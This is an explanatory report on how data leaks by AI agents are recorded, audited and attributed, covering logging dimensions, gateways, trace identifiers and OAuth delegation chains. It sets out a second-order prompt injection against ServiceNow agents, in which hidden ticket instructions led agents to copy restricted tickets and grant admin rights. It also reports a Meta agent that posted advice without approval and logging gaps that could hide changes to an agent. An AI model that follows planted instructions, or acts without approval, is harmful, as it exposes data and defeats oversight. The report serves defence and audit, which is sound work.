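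In the defence tests, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48 to 1 per cent but left leaks through internal channels at 31 per cent. Instructions to respect privacy reduced leaks in answers to 19 per cent but barely changed internal leaks. In a separate trial of 120 scenarios, a prototype filter that inspected messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent.

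Gupta and colleagues found a similar trade-off using more recent models and 265 scenarios. Violations were far less common when each user had a separate agent that could see only that user's facts, largely because the agents shared less of everything. The agents were more likely to pass on unsuitable information if it looked relevant to the task than if it was plainly unrelated. This makes review harder, since the leaked details look as if they belong in the message. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents also become more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents disclose theirs, so testing one agent on its own may understate the problem.

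To find leaks of this kind, an investigator needs the text, sender and recipient of every message, not just the parent agent's history.

### Stored memory

An agent can leak data by storing a note about one customer and retrieving it days later while answering another. The final answer of the first run is harmless. The later answer or email contains the leak, but a person checking it may not recognise the detail as another customer's, and the trace of that run doesn't show where the note came from.

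The record therefore has to include every memory write and retrieval, and link the note to the run and the customer it came from. Without that link, an investigator can show that the detail came from memory, but not whose it was or how it got there.

Gupta and colleagues compared systems without memory to systems with private memory, shared memory or both. Memory made agents better at leaving out information that the task did not call for, but it also increased the spread of facts to users who had no right to them. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, every run that leaked data into memory also leaked data in a message or a final answer. A reviewer could therefore have found all the affected runs by reading the messages and answers, but would still have had to inspect the memory to clean it up. Those tests did not check whether a note saved in one session could reach a different customer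 in a later session. Memory could cause a leak this way that no message in the first session would reveal.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the only one of these paths that requires an attacker. The attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a support ticket or a web page, and the agent follows them with whatever access it has.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. As an ordinary user, he wrote a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent brought in a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one Costello could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents sent records out by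 email and gave a user administrator rights.

Two default settings made this possible. The platform grouped agents into the same team when a customer deployed them in the same place, and let them discover each other. The agents also ran with the rights of the person who started them, in this case an administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* reported the finding in November 2025. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company said it would not change the system itself. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that ServiceNow emailed customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on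 themselves.

ServiceNow has a reasonable point, because it sells agents that specialise and cooperate, and customers can put them in separate teams or require a person to approve sensitive actions. But AppOmni found that customers often don't realise the platform has grouped their agents, so those customers are unlikely to change the setting. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, so it benefits from concern about this risk. It demonstrated the method on its own accounts, and none of these reports describes a real theft that used it.

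An access log for the restricted ticket might look normal, since an administrator's account had opened it. To see the leak, an investigator would need the delegation chain from the administrator through the first agent to the second, both agents' tool calls, and the text of the ticket that triggered them. A check of the final answer could easily have missed the leak, because Costello's instructions told the agent to continue with its original task afterwards, so the administrator might have received just the category they had asked for.

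### People acting on an agent's advice

An agent can also expose data without accessing it. In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, and unauthorised colleagues gained access to sensitive company and user data.

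The security incident at Meta lasted over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the problem. A person could have given the same bad advice, but The Verge wrote that a person might have tested it further before sharing it.

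According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Meta also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. If nobody opened the data, this was an exposure and not a leak. Meta would need logs from the affected systems to know whether anyone did. It has not published those logs, and the reliability of its statement depends on how complete they were.

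The agent's own trace could show the advice and the missing approval, but the exposure would appear only in a record of the employee's change to the systems and of who opened the data afterwards. Checking final answers is usually a weak safeguard, but in this case an engineer who checked whether the advice was correct could have prevented the incident. A privacy filter would have passed the reply because, as far as anyone has reported, it contained no sensitive data.

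### What a record could have changed

Excess access is the main cause of broad queries and of secrets in the prompt. If the coding agent had received only the GitLab token, the other passwords would not have left the file, whether or not anyone kept a log. Excess access also caused most of the damage in the ServiceNow test, although the hidden instructions triggered it. It only partly explains leaks through messages and memory, because an agent that legitimately holds a fact can still pass it to the wrong recipient, as the agent with the background check did.

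When a leak happens in a single action, as with the misdirected customer email, the background check and the restricted ticket, a record can document the leak but not prevent it, unless software checks the action before it goes through. At Meta, a record of the agent's unapproved post would have explained part of the incident afterwards. Shortening the two hours would have required an alert about the change in access, which would have to come from the affected systems rather than the agent's trace.

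Review could have made the most difference in the NordLayer case. It would not have prevented the first transmission of the passwords, but someone who read the list of files after that session could have replaced the passwords almost three weeks earlier and moved the token elsewhere. The agent might then never have searched the environment variables. Review could also catch a stored note before anyone retrieves it, or a broad query that runs with every billing question.

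Reviewing one clean run is not enough, however. When Guo and colleagues repeated each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than after a single run. An agent that handles a task properly once may leak on the same task later, so reviewers have to keep sampling runs.

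## What a complete record contains and how it is captured

Sampling an agent's runs helps only if the entries contain what the reviewer needs. An entry that reads "database queried, 10:02" would not have revealed the faulty query in the customer email case. Nian and colleagues propose ways to measure what a record lacks, which help explain how a log can look nearly complete and still lack the one field the reviewer needs.

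### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an audit should reach. They write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it took place, ν is the finding that it complied with a rule or violated it, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the protection of the evidence against later changes. Each part requires something different of the record, which gives five dimensions:

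| Dimension | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions in the record; share of required fields in each entry |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
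| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four levels, from no protection to digitally signed entries |

A policy-relevant action is one that a rule could forbid or restrict, such as a file read, an external request or an approval. The model's internal states do not count.

Evidence integrity comes first, because someone who can edit the log unnoticed could make it look perfect in every other respect. Policy checkability depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage, since an auditor cannot check a rule against an action or phase missing from the record. Responsibility attribution is more independent. For example, an auditor may be able to prove that an email broke a rule but not know who requested it.

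Nian and colleagues considered whether the list needs a sixth dimension. They place timeliness under policy checkability, as the delay between a violation and the point when someone could determine from the record that it occurred. They treat privacy as a limit on how a company collects evidence, not as a dimension. They do not formally prove that five dimensions are enough. Privacy rules can also lower a company's scores directly, because a company that may not store the text of customers' emails loses fields that the dimensions need.

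### Scoring the customer email

Three of the measures have simple formulas. Let R be the set of policy-relevant actions in a run, and let C be those with at least one field in the record. For each action s, let N(s) be the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect, and H(s) the fields the record holds. Then:

- action coverage rate = |C| ÷ |R|
- record fidelity = the average, over all actions in C, of |N(s) ∩ H(s)| ÷ |N(s)|
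- lifecycle phase coverage = observed phases ÷ all phases

A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of one kind, such as a series of lookups. It counts as observed if an auditor can tell from the record that it took place and what kind of phase it was.

Take the version of the email run in which a policy check blocks the first attempt, and add a subagent that writes the draft. The run then has ten policy-relevant actions in six phases, and the company's log lacks two of them:

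| Phase | Policy-relevant actions | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Find the account; query the billing database; read a stored note; query the outside service | All four |
| Drafting | Hand the writing to a subagent; save the draft | Both |
| First attempt | Try to send the email (blocked) | No |
| Revision | Save a changed draft | Yes |
| Approval | A colleague approves the new draft | No |
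| Sending | Send the email | Yes |

The action coverage rate is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and the phase coverage is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

To calculate record fidelity, suppose an auditor needs five fields for each action: its name, time, inputs and result, and the account it ran under. The log never stores results, and it also omits the inputs for the four lookups. Those four entries have three of the five fields, and the other four entries have four. The record fidelity is therefore (4 × 3/5 + 4 × 4/5) ÷ 8 = 0.7. This average excludes the two actions missing from the log. Across all ten actions, the company has 28 of the 50 required fields, or 56 per cent.

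Nobody could find the other customer's data in this log, despite its fairly high coverage rate of 0.8, because the missing results include the rows that the database returned. The formulas give every action the same weight, so losing an approval lowers the scores no more than losing a saved draft. Nian and colleagues also measure gap burden, which is the total length of the missing phases in steps or in time. In this run it is two steps, or several hours if the colleague was slow to approve the draft. Neither unit reflects how important the missing phases were.

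A company cannot calculate the coverage rate from its log alone, because it has to know about all ten actions, including the two missing from the log. It can run a test in which staff plan the actions in advance and then look for each one in the log, or it can compare the log with a fuller record from another system.

### A rule that the log cannot settle

A missing field does more damage than these averages indicate, because an auditor cannot tell whether a rule was followed if the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains. For example, a rule might forbid any message from going outside the company after the agent has read customer data, unless someone reviews the message first. To apply this rule, an auditor needs to know the order of the actions, the recipient, whether anyone reviewed the message, and the class of data the agent read, such as "customer data" or "public price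 list".

Suppose the company has repaired its log so that reviews now appear in it. In a later run, the log contains a database query at 10:02, an email to an outside address at 10:09 and no review. The run complied with the rule if the query returned a public price list, but violated it if the query returned a customer's bill. It is impossible to tell from the log which happened, because no entry gives the data class.

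If a log's format omits a field, auditors cannot use the log to check any rule that depends on that field. For example, if four of a company's ten rules depend on the data class and the log does not record it, auditors can check at most six of the rules from the log.

Nian and colleagues' definition of an undecidable rule is slightly too strict. It counts the rule as undecidable whenever the log lacks the data class, but if the log records that a colleague reviewed the email, the run complied whatever the agent had read. An auditor could therefore clear the reviewed emails but could not tell whether the unreviewed ones complied, and those are the most likely to have broken the rule.

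The definition also allows the entries to come from more than one log. If the database logs which tables each query read, and the auditor can match that log to the run, then the 10:02 query does have a data class.

### What an entry should hold

Advice for practitioners covers much of the same ground as the academic framework. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, recommends logging the user or agent behind each action, the model version and policy settings, times, inputs, outputs, the resources accessed, and whether the action succeeded. It also asks for errors, handoffs between tools and human intervention. Nian and colleagues add the phase of the run, the chain of callers and the approval state. With the data class from the rule above, a usable entry would hold:

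- an identifier for the run, and another for the step that triggered this one
- the person who made the request, the agent and the account it used
- the time and the phase of the run
- the tool and its inputs, including the recipient of any message
- the result, or a reference to it, and whether the action succeeded
- the resource and the class of data in it
- the decision of any policy check, and who approved or overrode it
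- the versions of the model and of the policy settings

Logging a reference to a result is often better than logging the full result. The customer numbers from the returned rows would be enough to reveal the faulty query, while storing the full rows would put a second copy of the customers' data in the log.

### Events that go missing

According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals or handoffs as identifiable phases. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) illustrates how this can happen in ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files in 29 modules. Yu searched the code for patterns typical of functions such as logging and retries, and found that 68 files bypass the central component for reporting events and write log lines directly. Code for retries and recovery from failures is spread across 57 files, and the module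 for human approvals contains only one of the 17 files that deal with approvals.

Blocked attempts are particularly hard to capture. The ZeroClaw framework limits how often a tool may run, but its developers wrote this limit three separate times. One version reports a refusal as a failed tool result, another as a program error and the third as a short piece of text. Software that collects refusals has to recognise all three formats, and it will miss a fourth if someone adds one. Yu found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions anywhere in the framework.

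These problems persisted as ZeroClaw grew. Over four versions, the number of files rose from 91 to 200, while the share with direct logging stayed between 32 and 37 per cent. New code was evidently written in the same way as the old. However, Yu studied only one framework, and a keyword search cannot show that an event was lost, because a line written directly may still end up in the same log file. His study is better evidence of inconsistent records than of missing ones.

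Yu proposes wrapping each tool function in standard code that writes an entry before the action, after it and when an error occurs. The entry written beforehand survives if the program crashes halfway. But Yu recommends running authorisation and other checks before the audit step, so a call stopped by a check is recorded only if the check itself reports it. His design calls for such reports when an agent exceeds its permitted scope or the software detects possible prompt injection. Putting the audit step first would be simpler and would record every attempt.

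### Where to capture the record

A company can record an agent's actions in four places, and each has different gaps:

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, memory reads, handoffs, retries and the order of steps | Actions that bypass its logging code; what happens inside a tool or outside service |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Each call that passes through it, including blocked calls, with inputs, outputs and policy decisions | Calls that take another route; often the callers further up the delegation chain |
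| Operating system or network | Files opened, programs started and connections made, whichever software caused them | The request behind them; the content of encrypted traffic |
| Receiving service | What the service did, such as the rows it returned | Actions elsewhere; often the person or agent behind a shared account |

The framework is the only one of these that normally has the full text sent to the model. If the other customer's details came from a stored note, the framework's record could show the note entering the prompt. But the program under examination writes this record itself, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to delete or change it.

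A gateway is separate software that receives each tool call before the tool does. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gateway that some of them built. It stores each call's name, inputs, output, time and policy decision, and distinguishes allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls. It would have recorded the blocked email and the approval, both missing from the log in the example, provided the colleague approved the draft through it. Aegis identifies the immediate caller and the session, but not the full chain from the employee through any other agents. A gateway also does not record notes that the framework adds to the prompt without a tool call.

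Scripts are the main reason to record at the operating system level. An agent that runs a script makes one tool call, but the script may open fifty files and contact an outside server. The framework and the gateway would record the command, while the operating system could record each file and the connection. The operating system's entries are numerous and hard to interpret, since "process 4312 opened customers.csv" doesn't show which employee request led to it. If the agent queries a database hosted by another company, the local machine may show only an encrypted connection.

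The receiving service holds the best evidence of what an action did. A mail server's log, unlike the agent's own final message, can show whether an email left the company. The service's log also covers agents that the company doesn't know about and actions that take an unexpected route, as in NordLayer's case, where a newly created token was used to read internal documentation. But if many agents use the same account, the log may not show which one acted.

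A company that wants to enforce rules on tool calls has good reason to start with a gateway, which can both block a call and record the attempt. It should also keep the logs that its databases and mail servers already produce, since these are usually cheap to store and can be used to check the gateway's records.

### Joining the records

Records from different places are most useful when they share a trace identifier. The harness generates this number, usually at random, when a run begins and keeps it until the run ends. Each step also has its own span identifier. When the agent queries the database, the request carries the trace identifier and the span identifier of the step that made it. The gateway writes both into its entry, creates a new span identifier for its own work, and sends that to the database with the trace identifier. The database does the same. An investigator can then search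 every log for one trace identifier and use the references between spans to arrange the entries as a tree.

In the run with the 10:02 query, the framework might record the employee's request, the gateway might record the query text, and the database might record the table name and the customer numbers it returned. The table name identifies the missing data class, so the auditor can now determine that the unreviewed email broke the rule.

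Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match entries by time and account. This may work when one agent is running, but not when many use the same account at once.

The chain breaks wherever a component does not pass on the identifier. An older database may ignore it, an outside company may not share its log entries, and a colleague who approves a draft in a chat program leaves a record without the identifier. Operating systems do not normally attach it to file reads, so the company running the agent has to record which process belonged to which run. Stored memory also breaks the chain unless each note includes the identifier of the run that created it.

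A matching identifier also does not prove which agent or person was responsible for an action, because any program that can send a request can copy an identifier. Linking an action reliably to an agent and a person requires further methods.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

Records are also easier to combine if different products use the same name for the same thing. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of such names, which it calls semantic conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers inputs and outputs, performance figures, model calls and agent operations. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines span types for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool.

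The conventions have grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a vendor of software for storing monitoring data, describes the changes by version. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Version 1.41 introduced workflow spans and separated calls to an agent running elsewhere from calls to one in the same program, which should make handoffs easier to follow.

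OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are not yet stable. In May 2026 their status was "Development", with no public date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's registry page, *Gen AI*, now directs readers to a separate repository for the conventions. According to the vendor TrueFoundry, that repository was still in development as of August 2026.

Field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions can change between versions. Version 1.37, for example, replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep the older names as the default and offer the newest ones as an option. Two products can both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same field, so an investigator who searches only for the new name will miss entries from the older product. A company that keeps its records for years should store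 the version of the conventions with them.

The MCP conventions may be the most useful part of OpenTelemetry for audits. They define one span for the agent's side of a call and another for the tool's side, and specify how to pass the trace identifier between them. But OpenTelemetry's page on agents has no span type for an approval. Developers can mark a blocked call as a failed tool span and add an approval field, although two companies would probably name it differently. OpenTelemetry makes it easier to join records, but a company still has to add the fields that its own rules require.

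### How common the gaps are, and the cost of closing them

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects with Agent Audit, a tool that examines code without running it. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 (44 per cent) as critical. It placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent of all findings concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without checking it.

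These findings are only a proxy for auditability, because a function's protections, such as input checks, do not determine how fully it logs its calls. Nian and colleagues argue that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but untested. The choice of projects also weakens the result. Two of them, Generative Agents (a 2023 simulation of human behaviour) and MLAgentBench (a benchmark for machine learning research), do not resemble a customer service system.

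Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms. Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and an automatic sorting step classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions wide powers by design. The proportion may differ for the other six projects, but the paper reports no similar sorting for them. Yu's study of ZeroClaw is more direct evidence of poor records and comes from outside the group, though it covers only one framework.

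Aegis added little delay in a test of 1,000 consecutive tool calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which includes extracting the call's content, sending it to the gateway, classifying it and checking it against the rules. The delay was below 14.7 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls and below 23.1 for 99 per cent. At the median delay, 100 tool calls would add less than a second to a run, whereas a single model response typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

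Wrong decisions may be a bigger problem than delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen for the test, but it also flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless calls would be about 70 per cent. A gateway that only recorded calls would avoid this problem, but it would let the misdirected email through. The 8.3 milliseconds do not include the time a person takes to review a pending call, and Nian and colleagues give no figure for the cost of storing the records.

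Members of the group developed Agent Audit, Aegis, and a third tool that can partly infer which agent wrote which passage when logs are missing. They disclose this, call for independent replication, and acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system. Their results show that checking and recording each call can be fast, but not that the records would settle a real dispute.

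### When a vendor's own log has gaps

Many companies use agents built by a vendor and rely on the vendor's audit log. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could summarise a file without properly recording that it had read the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes his finding. Copilot's entry in the audit log normally lists the files it used, but the file was missing when the user made certain requests about how to present the answer.

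Korman calls the log "empty" in such cases. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) more specifically describes an audit event that did not include the file's name. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the conversation with Copilot was covered, but an auditor could not recover the file access, and a company counting Copilot events would not have noticed the problem.

Because of the gap, an employee could collect confidential documents before leaving for a competitor, and the log would not show which ones. The gap did not give anyone access to additional files, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open. It could also affect honest users. Korman says he found it by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, although he could not provide a screenshot of that first occurrence. No published account identifies a case in which someone exploited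 the gap.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish his findings on 18 August. The company rated the flaw "important" but did not assign it a CVE number, the public identifier for security vulnerabilities. Its first reason was that customers did not need to install anything, and its second was that only flaws rated "critical" qualified. Korman accepts that the second reason matched Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, he says, Microsoft told him that it did not plan to inform customers. Korman's account is the only source for these replies.

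After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to or citing it, and the audit record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. This was a single test by an independent author, but it supports Microsoft's claim to have closed the gap.

Microsoft's automatic fix was a reasonable response to the flaw, but it could only improve later log entries. Customers investigating an older leak needed to know that Copilot might have accessed a file even if the log didn't show it. Microsoft also stores Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes, where the text of a summary could reveal which file it came from, but without a warning customers had no particular reason to look there. The log may also have been unreliable for a long time. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had drawn attention at the Black Hat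 security conference in August 2024 to faults in the logging of Copilot's file access.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a different gap in Microsoft's product for building agents. In September 2025, four kinds of administrative change were missing from the log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged: changing an agent's login requirements, changing the logging of its conversations, sharing the agent and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log, published the changes and extracted its data without leaving a record of any of these steps. Datadog, which sells software that looks for such changes, describes this sequence as a possibility, not an attack it observed.

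Customers can copy its method. The researchers created an agent, made each documented change, waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive and compared the log with Microsoft's list. This in effect tests action coverage with a known set of actions. When they repeated the test after the repair, all four kinds of entry appeared in October 2025, but two had become unreliable again by November. These were the entries for changes to login requirements and to conversation logging, the two that would matter most to someone investigating an exposed agent. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, so customers who depend on these entries will have to test for them regularly in their own systems.

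## Tying an action to an agent, a user and an owner

A log entry can be timely and complete and still attribute an action to the wrong party. The question of who sent a misdirected email has three parts: which software sent it, on whose authority it acted, and who is accountable for the result.

### One email, three answers

Suppose that in the customer email case, the company's support agent had a second agent look up the account, then wrote the reply and called the mail tool itself. The support agent sent the email on the authority of the employee who had asked for a reply and, if the company requires approval, the colleague who approved the draft.

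Responsibility for the leak depends on what went wrong. The responsible party is probably the employee if the account number was wrong, the team that configured the agent if the query was too broad, and the vendor if the outside service supplied wrong details. The software and the authority are the same in all three cases, so an investigator can establish both and still not know who is responsible.

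A company can settle part of this in advance by naming an owner for each agent, but the owner of the support agent may have had nothing to do with the error. Identity systems deal mainly with which software acted and on whose authority, and ordinary credentials can obscure even that.

### How credentials hide the agent

A program has to present a credential before a service will accept its requests. It may use an API key (a secret string sent with each request) or a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. An agent can also use the login of the person it works for.

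| Credential | What the service's log shows | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| API key shared by several agents | The key | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Service account | The account's name | The employee who made the request, and the agent if several use the account |
| Employee's own login | The employee's name | Any sign that an agent acted |

If five agents share an API key, the company also cannot cut off one of them without replacing the key for the other four.

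A borrowed login is the most misleading of these because the log contains a plausible name where it should have a gap. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this arrangement impersonation. The service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, so an investigator who finds the employee's name beside a database query may conclude that the employee ran it by hand.

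Borrowed logins can also cause harm while an agent is running. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician's agent that can process only text. The agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials and receives a patient's full records, including a video, as if it were the physician. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat that the agent did not use all the information. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

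Nian and colleagues measure attribution by how much of an action's delegation chain a log recovers. The chain for an action *s*, written ρ(*s*), runs from the software that executed the action back to the person who requested it. For the billing query, ρ(*s*) = (lookup agent, support agent, employee). A link counts as recovered only if the log identifies it and every link before it, starting with the executing software. If the log shows a service account used only by the lookup agent, it recovers one of the three links. If it shows only the employee's borrowed login, it recovers none, because it doesn't identify the lookup agent. Their main measure counts only complete chains, so the query would fail with either log.

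### Separate identities and narrow credentials

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose agent identifiers, which indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. They treat identifiers as a broader form of watermark, the hidden mark that some developers put in generated text or images, because an identifier would also accompany an agent's use of tools and outside services. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that identifiers should indicate which developer is accountable. Investigators could then start with that developer, although a different company has often configured the agent.

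Any program can copy an identifier that is only a label, and trace identifiers have the same weakness. Cryptographic identities are harder to fake because a program has to prove that it holds a secret key. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing these identities to running software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes SPIFFE among the candidate standards for agents. The draft leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity makes it easier to find everything an agent has done, while a new one for each task separates its runs. A company could record both kinds of identity.

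Credentials can also be narrow. For example, a credential might expire after a minute and allow an agent only to read billing records. This limits what a thief could do with it. Issuing a separate credential for each run also makes it possible to trace an action to the run that performed it.

Restricting the resources an agent may use is easier than restricting the tasks it may perform. A database can limit an agent to account 1187, but it cannot determine whether a query helps answer a customer's question. South and colleagues therefore recommend formal rules about resources as the foundation, and they consider ordinary-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. A user could still state the limits in ordinary language, a model would translate them into formal rules, and the user would check the result.

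### One token through two handoffs

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets one application use data held by another. For example, a calendar application can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar application obtains an access token, a piece of data that represents a limited permission, from an authorisation server and presents it to the airline, so it does not need the traveller's password.

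RFC 8693 describes how software can exchange one token for another. In one form, called delegation, the software sends the server a token for the person and a token for itself. The server can then issue a new token that identifies the person in the "sub" field and the software in the "act" field.

In the customer email case, this could work as follows:

1. The employee asks the support agent to answer the customer. The agent exchanges the employee's token and its own for one with the employee in "sub" and the support agent in "act".
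2. The support agent hands the account lookup to the lookup agent and passes on this token. The lookup agent exchanges it, together with its own, for a token that the billing database will accept.

The contents of the final token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://billing.company.example",
  "exp": 1791367380,
  "scope": "billing:read",
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
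  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Here "iss" is the server that issued the token, "aud" is the service meant to accept it, and "scope" is the permission. The expiry time, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:03 UTC on 7 October 2026. The outer "act" identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the previous agent. If the database logs these fields with a query at 10:02, an investigator can see that the lookup agent ran the query for the employee, after a handoff from the support agent.

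The chain provides only limited security. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only", and the database must not use them to decide whether to grant access. It can record that the support agent was involved but cannot refuse the query for that reason. The authorisation server also need not issue a token that identifies several parties. If the token is a bearer token, whoever holds it can use it, so a program that stole it could query the database under the lookup agent's name until 10:03.

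Revoking a permission is also difficult. If the company revokes the employee's token at 10:02, the lookup agent's token may still work, because the standard does not automatically pass revocations on. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal called VERA that revokes individual links in the delegation graph. Under VERA, an agent that serves several people keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. The review also covers credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it received.

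South and colleagues propose that the user sign the delegation. Their design uses an identity token for the user, another for the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and sets limits and an expiry time. A service could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that a particular person delegated the task, and that the permissions cover the request. The delegation token could also include an address where services can log the agent's actions.

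A signature from the employee is better evidence of authority than an entry written by the company's server. But it does not ensure that the user knowingly granted the listed privileges, although South and colleagues claim it does. They warn elsewhere in the paper that people who see frequent authorisation requests may approve them without reviewing them properly, and a signature given that way looks the same as one given after careful review.

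### NIST and IETF work in 2026

Official work on agent identity was still at an early stage in 2026. In January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation invited comments on the security of agent systems through a notice in the Federal Register (2026), with a deadline of 9 March. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the draft by Booth and colleagues and took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April.

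The draft proposes a demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practical guide. The work would mostly apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues also ask how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it, and how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

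Two industry coalitions asked NIST for a clear separation between human intent and agent execution, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The draft drew over 600 formal responses in total, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk scheduled for 10 November 2026. In the announcement, Galluzzo, who co-wrote the draft, still calls the demonstration project "planned".

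At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes standards such as RFC 8693, several drafts try to repair the weak delegation chain:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain over successive exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, which differ in part in how much of the chain a token discloses.
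- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, gives separate fields to the registered application, the person who authorises the action and the software that acts. Another field classifies the actor, so a service could distinguish types of actor automatically.
- *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) leaves "act" to identify the immediate actor and adds a new field for the detailed history of the delegation.

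These drafts overlap, and companies that adopt different ones may be unable to read each other's delegation chains. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months unless updated, and the IETF lets people cite them only as work in progress. A company that needs delegation chains now can use RFC 8693 within its own systems, where it controls both the authorisation server and the services that log the tokens.

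### Permission is not cause

A valid token shows that its holder had a certain permission when the service checked it, but not what caused an outcome. Nian and colleagues make this criticism of South and colleagues' design, which they say covers the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run. They think tracing who caused an outcome across several agents is largely an open problem.

With the token above, the database would log the same employee, agents and permission whether the employee typed the wrong account number or the query was too broad. Limiting the token's scope to one account would help more, because the token would then show which account the request concerned.

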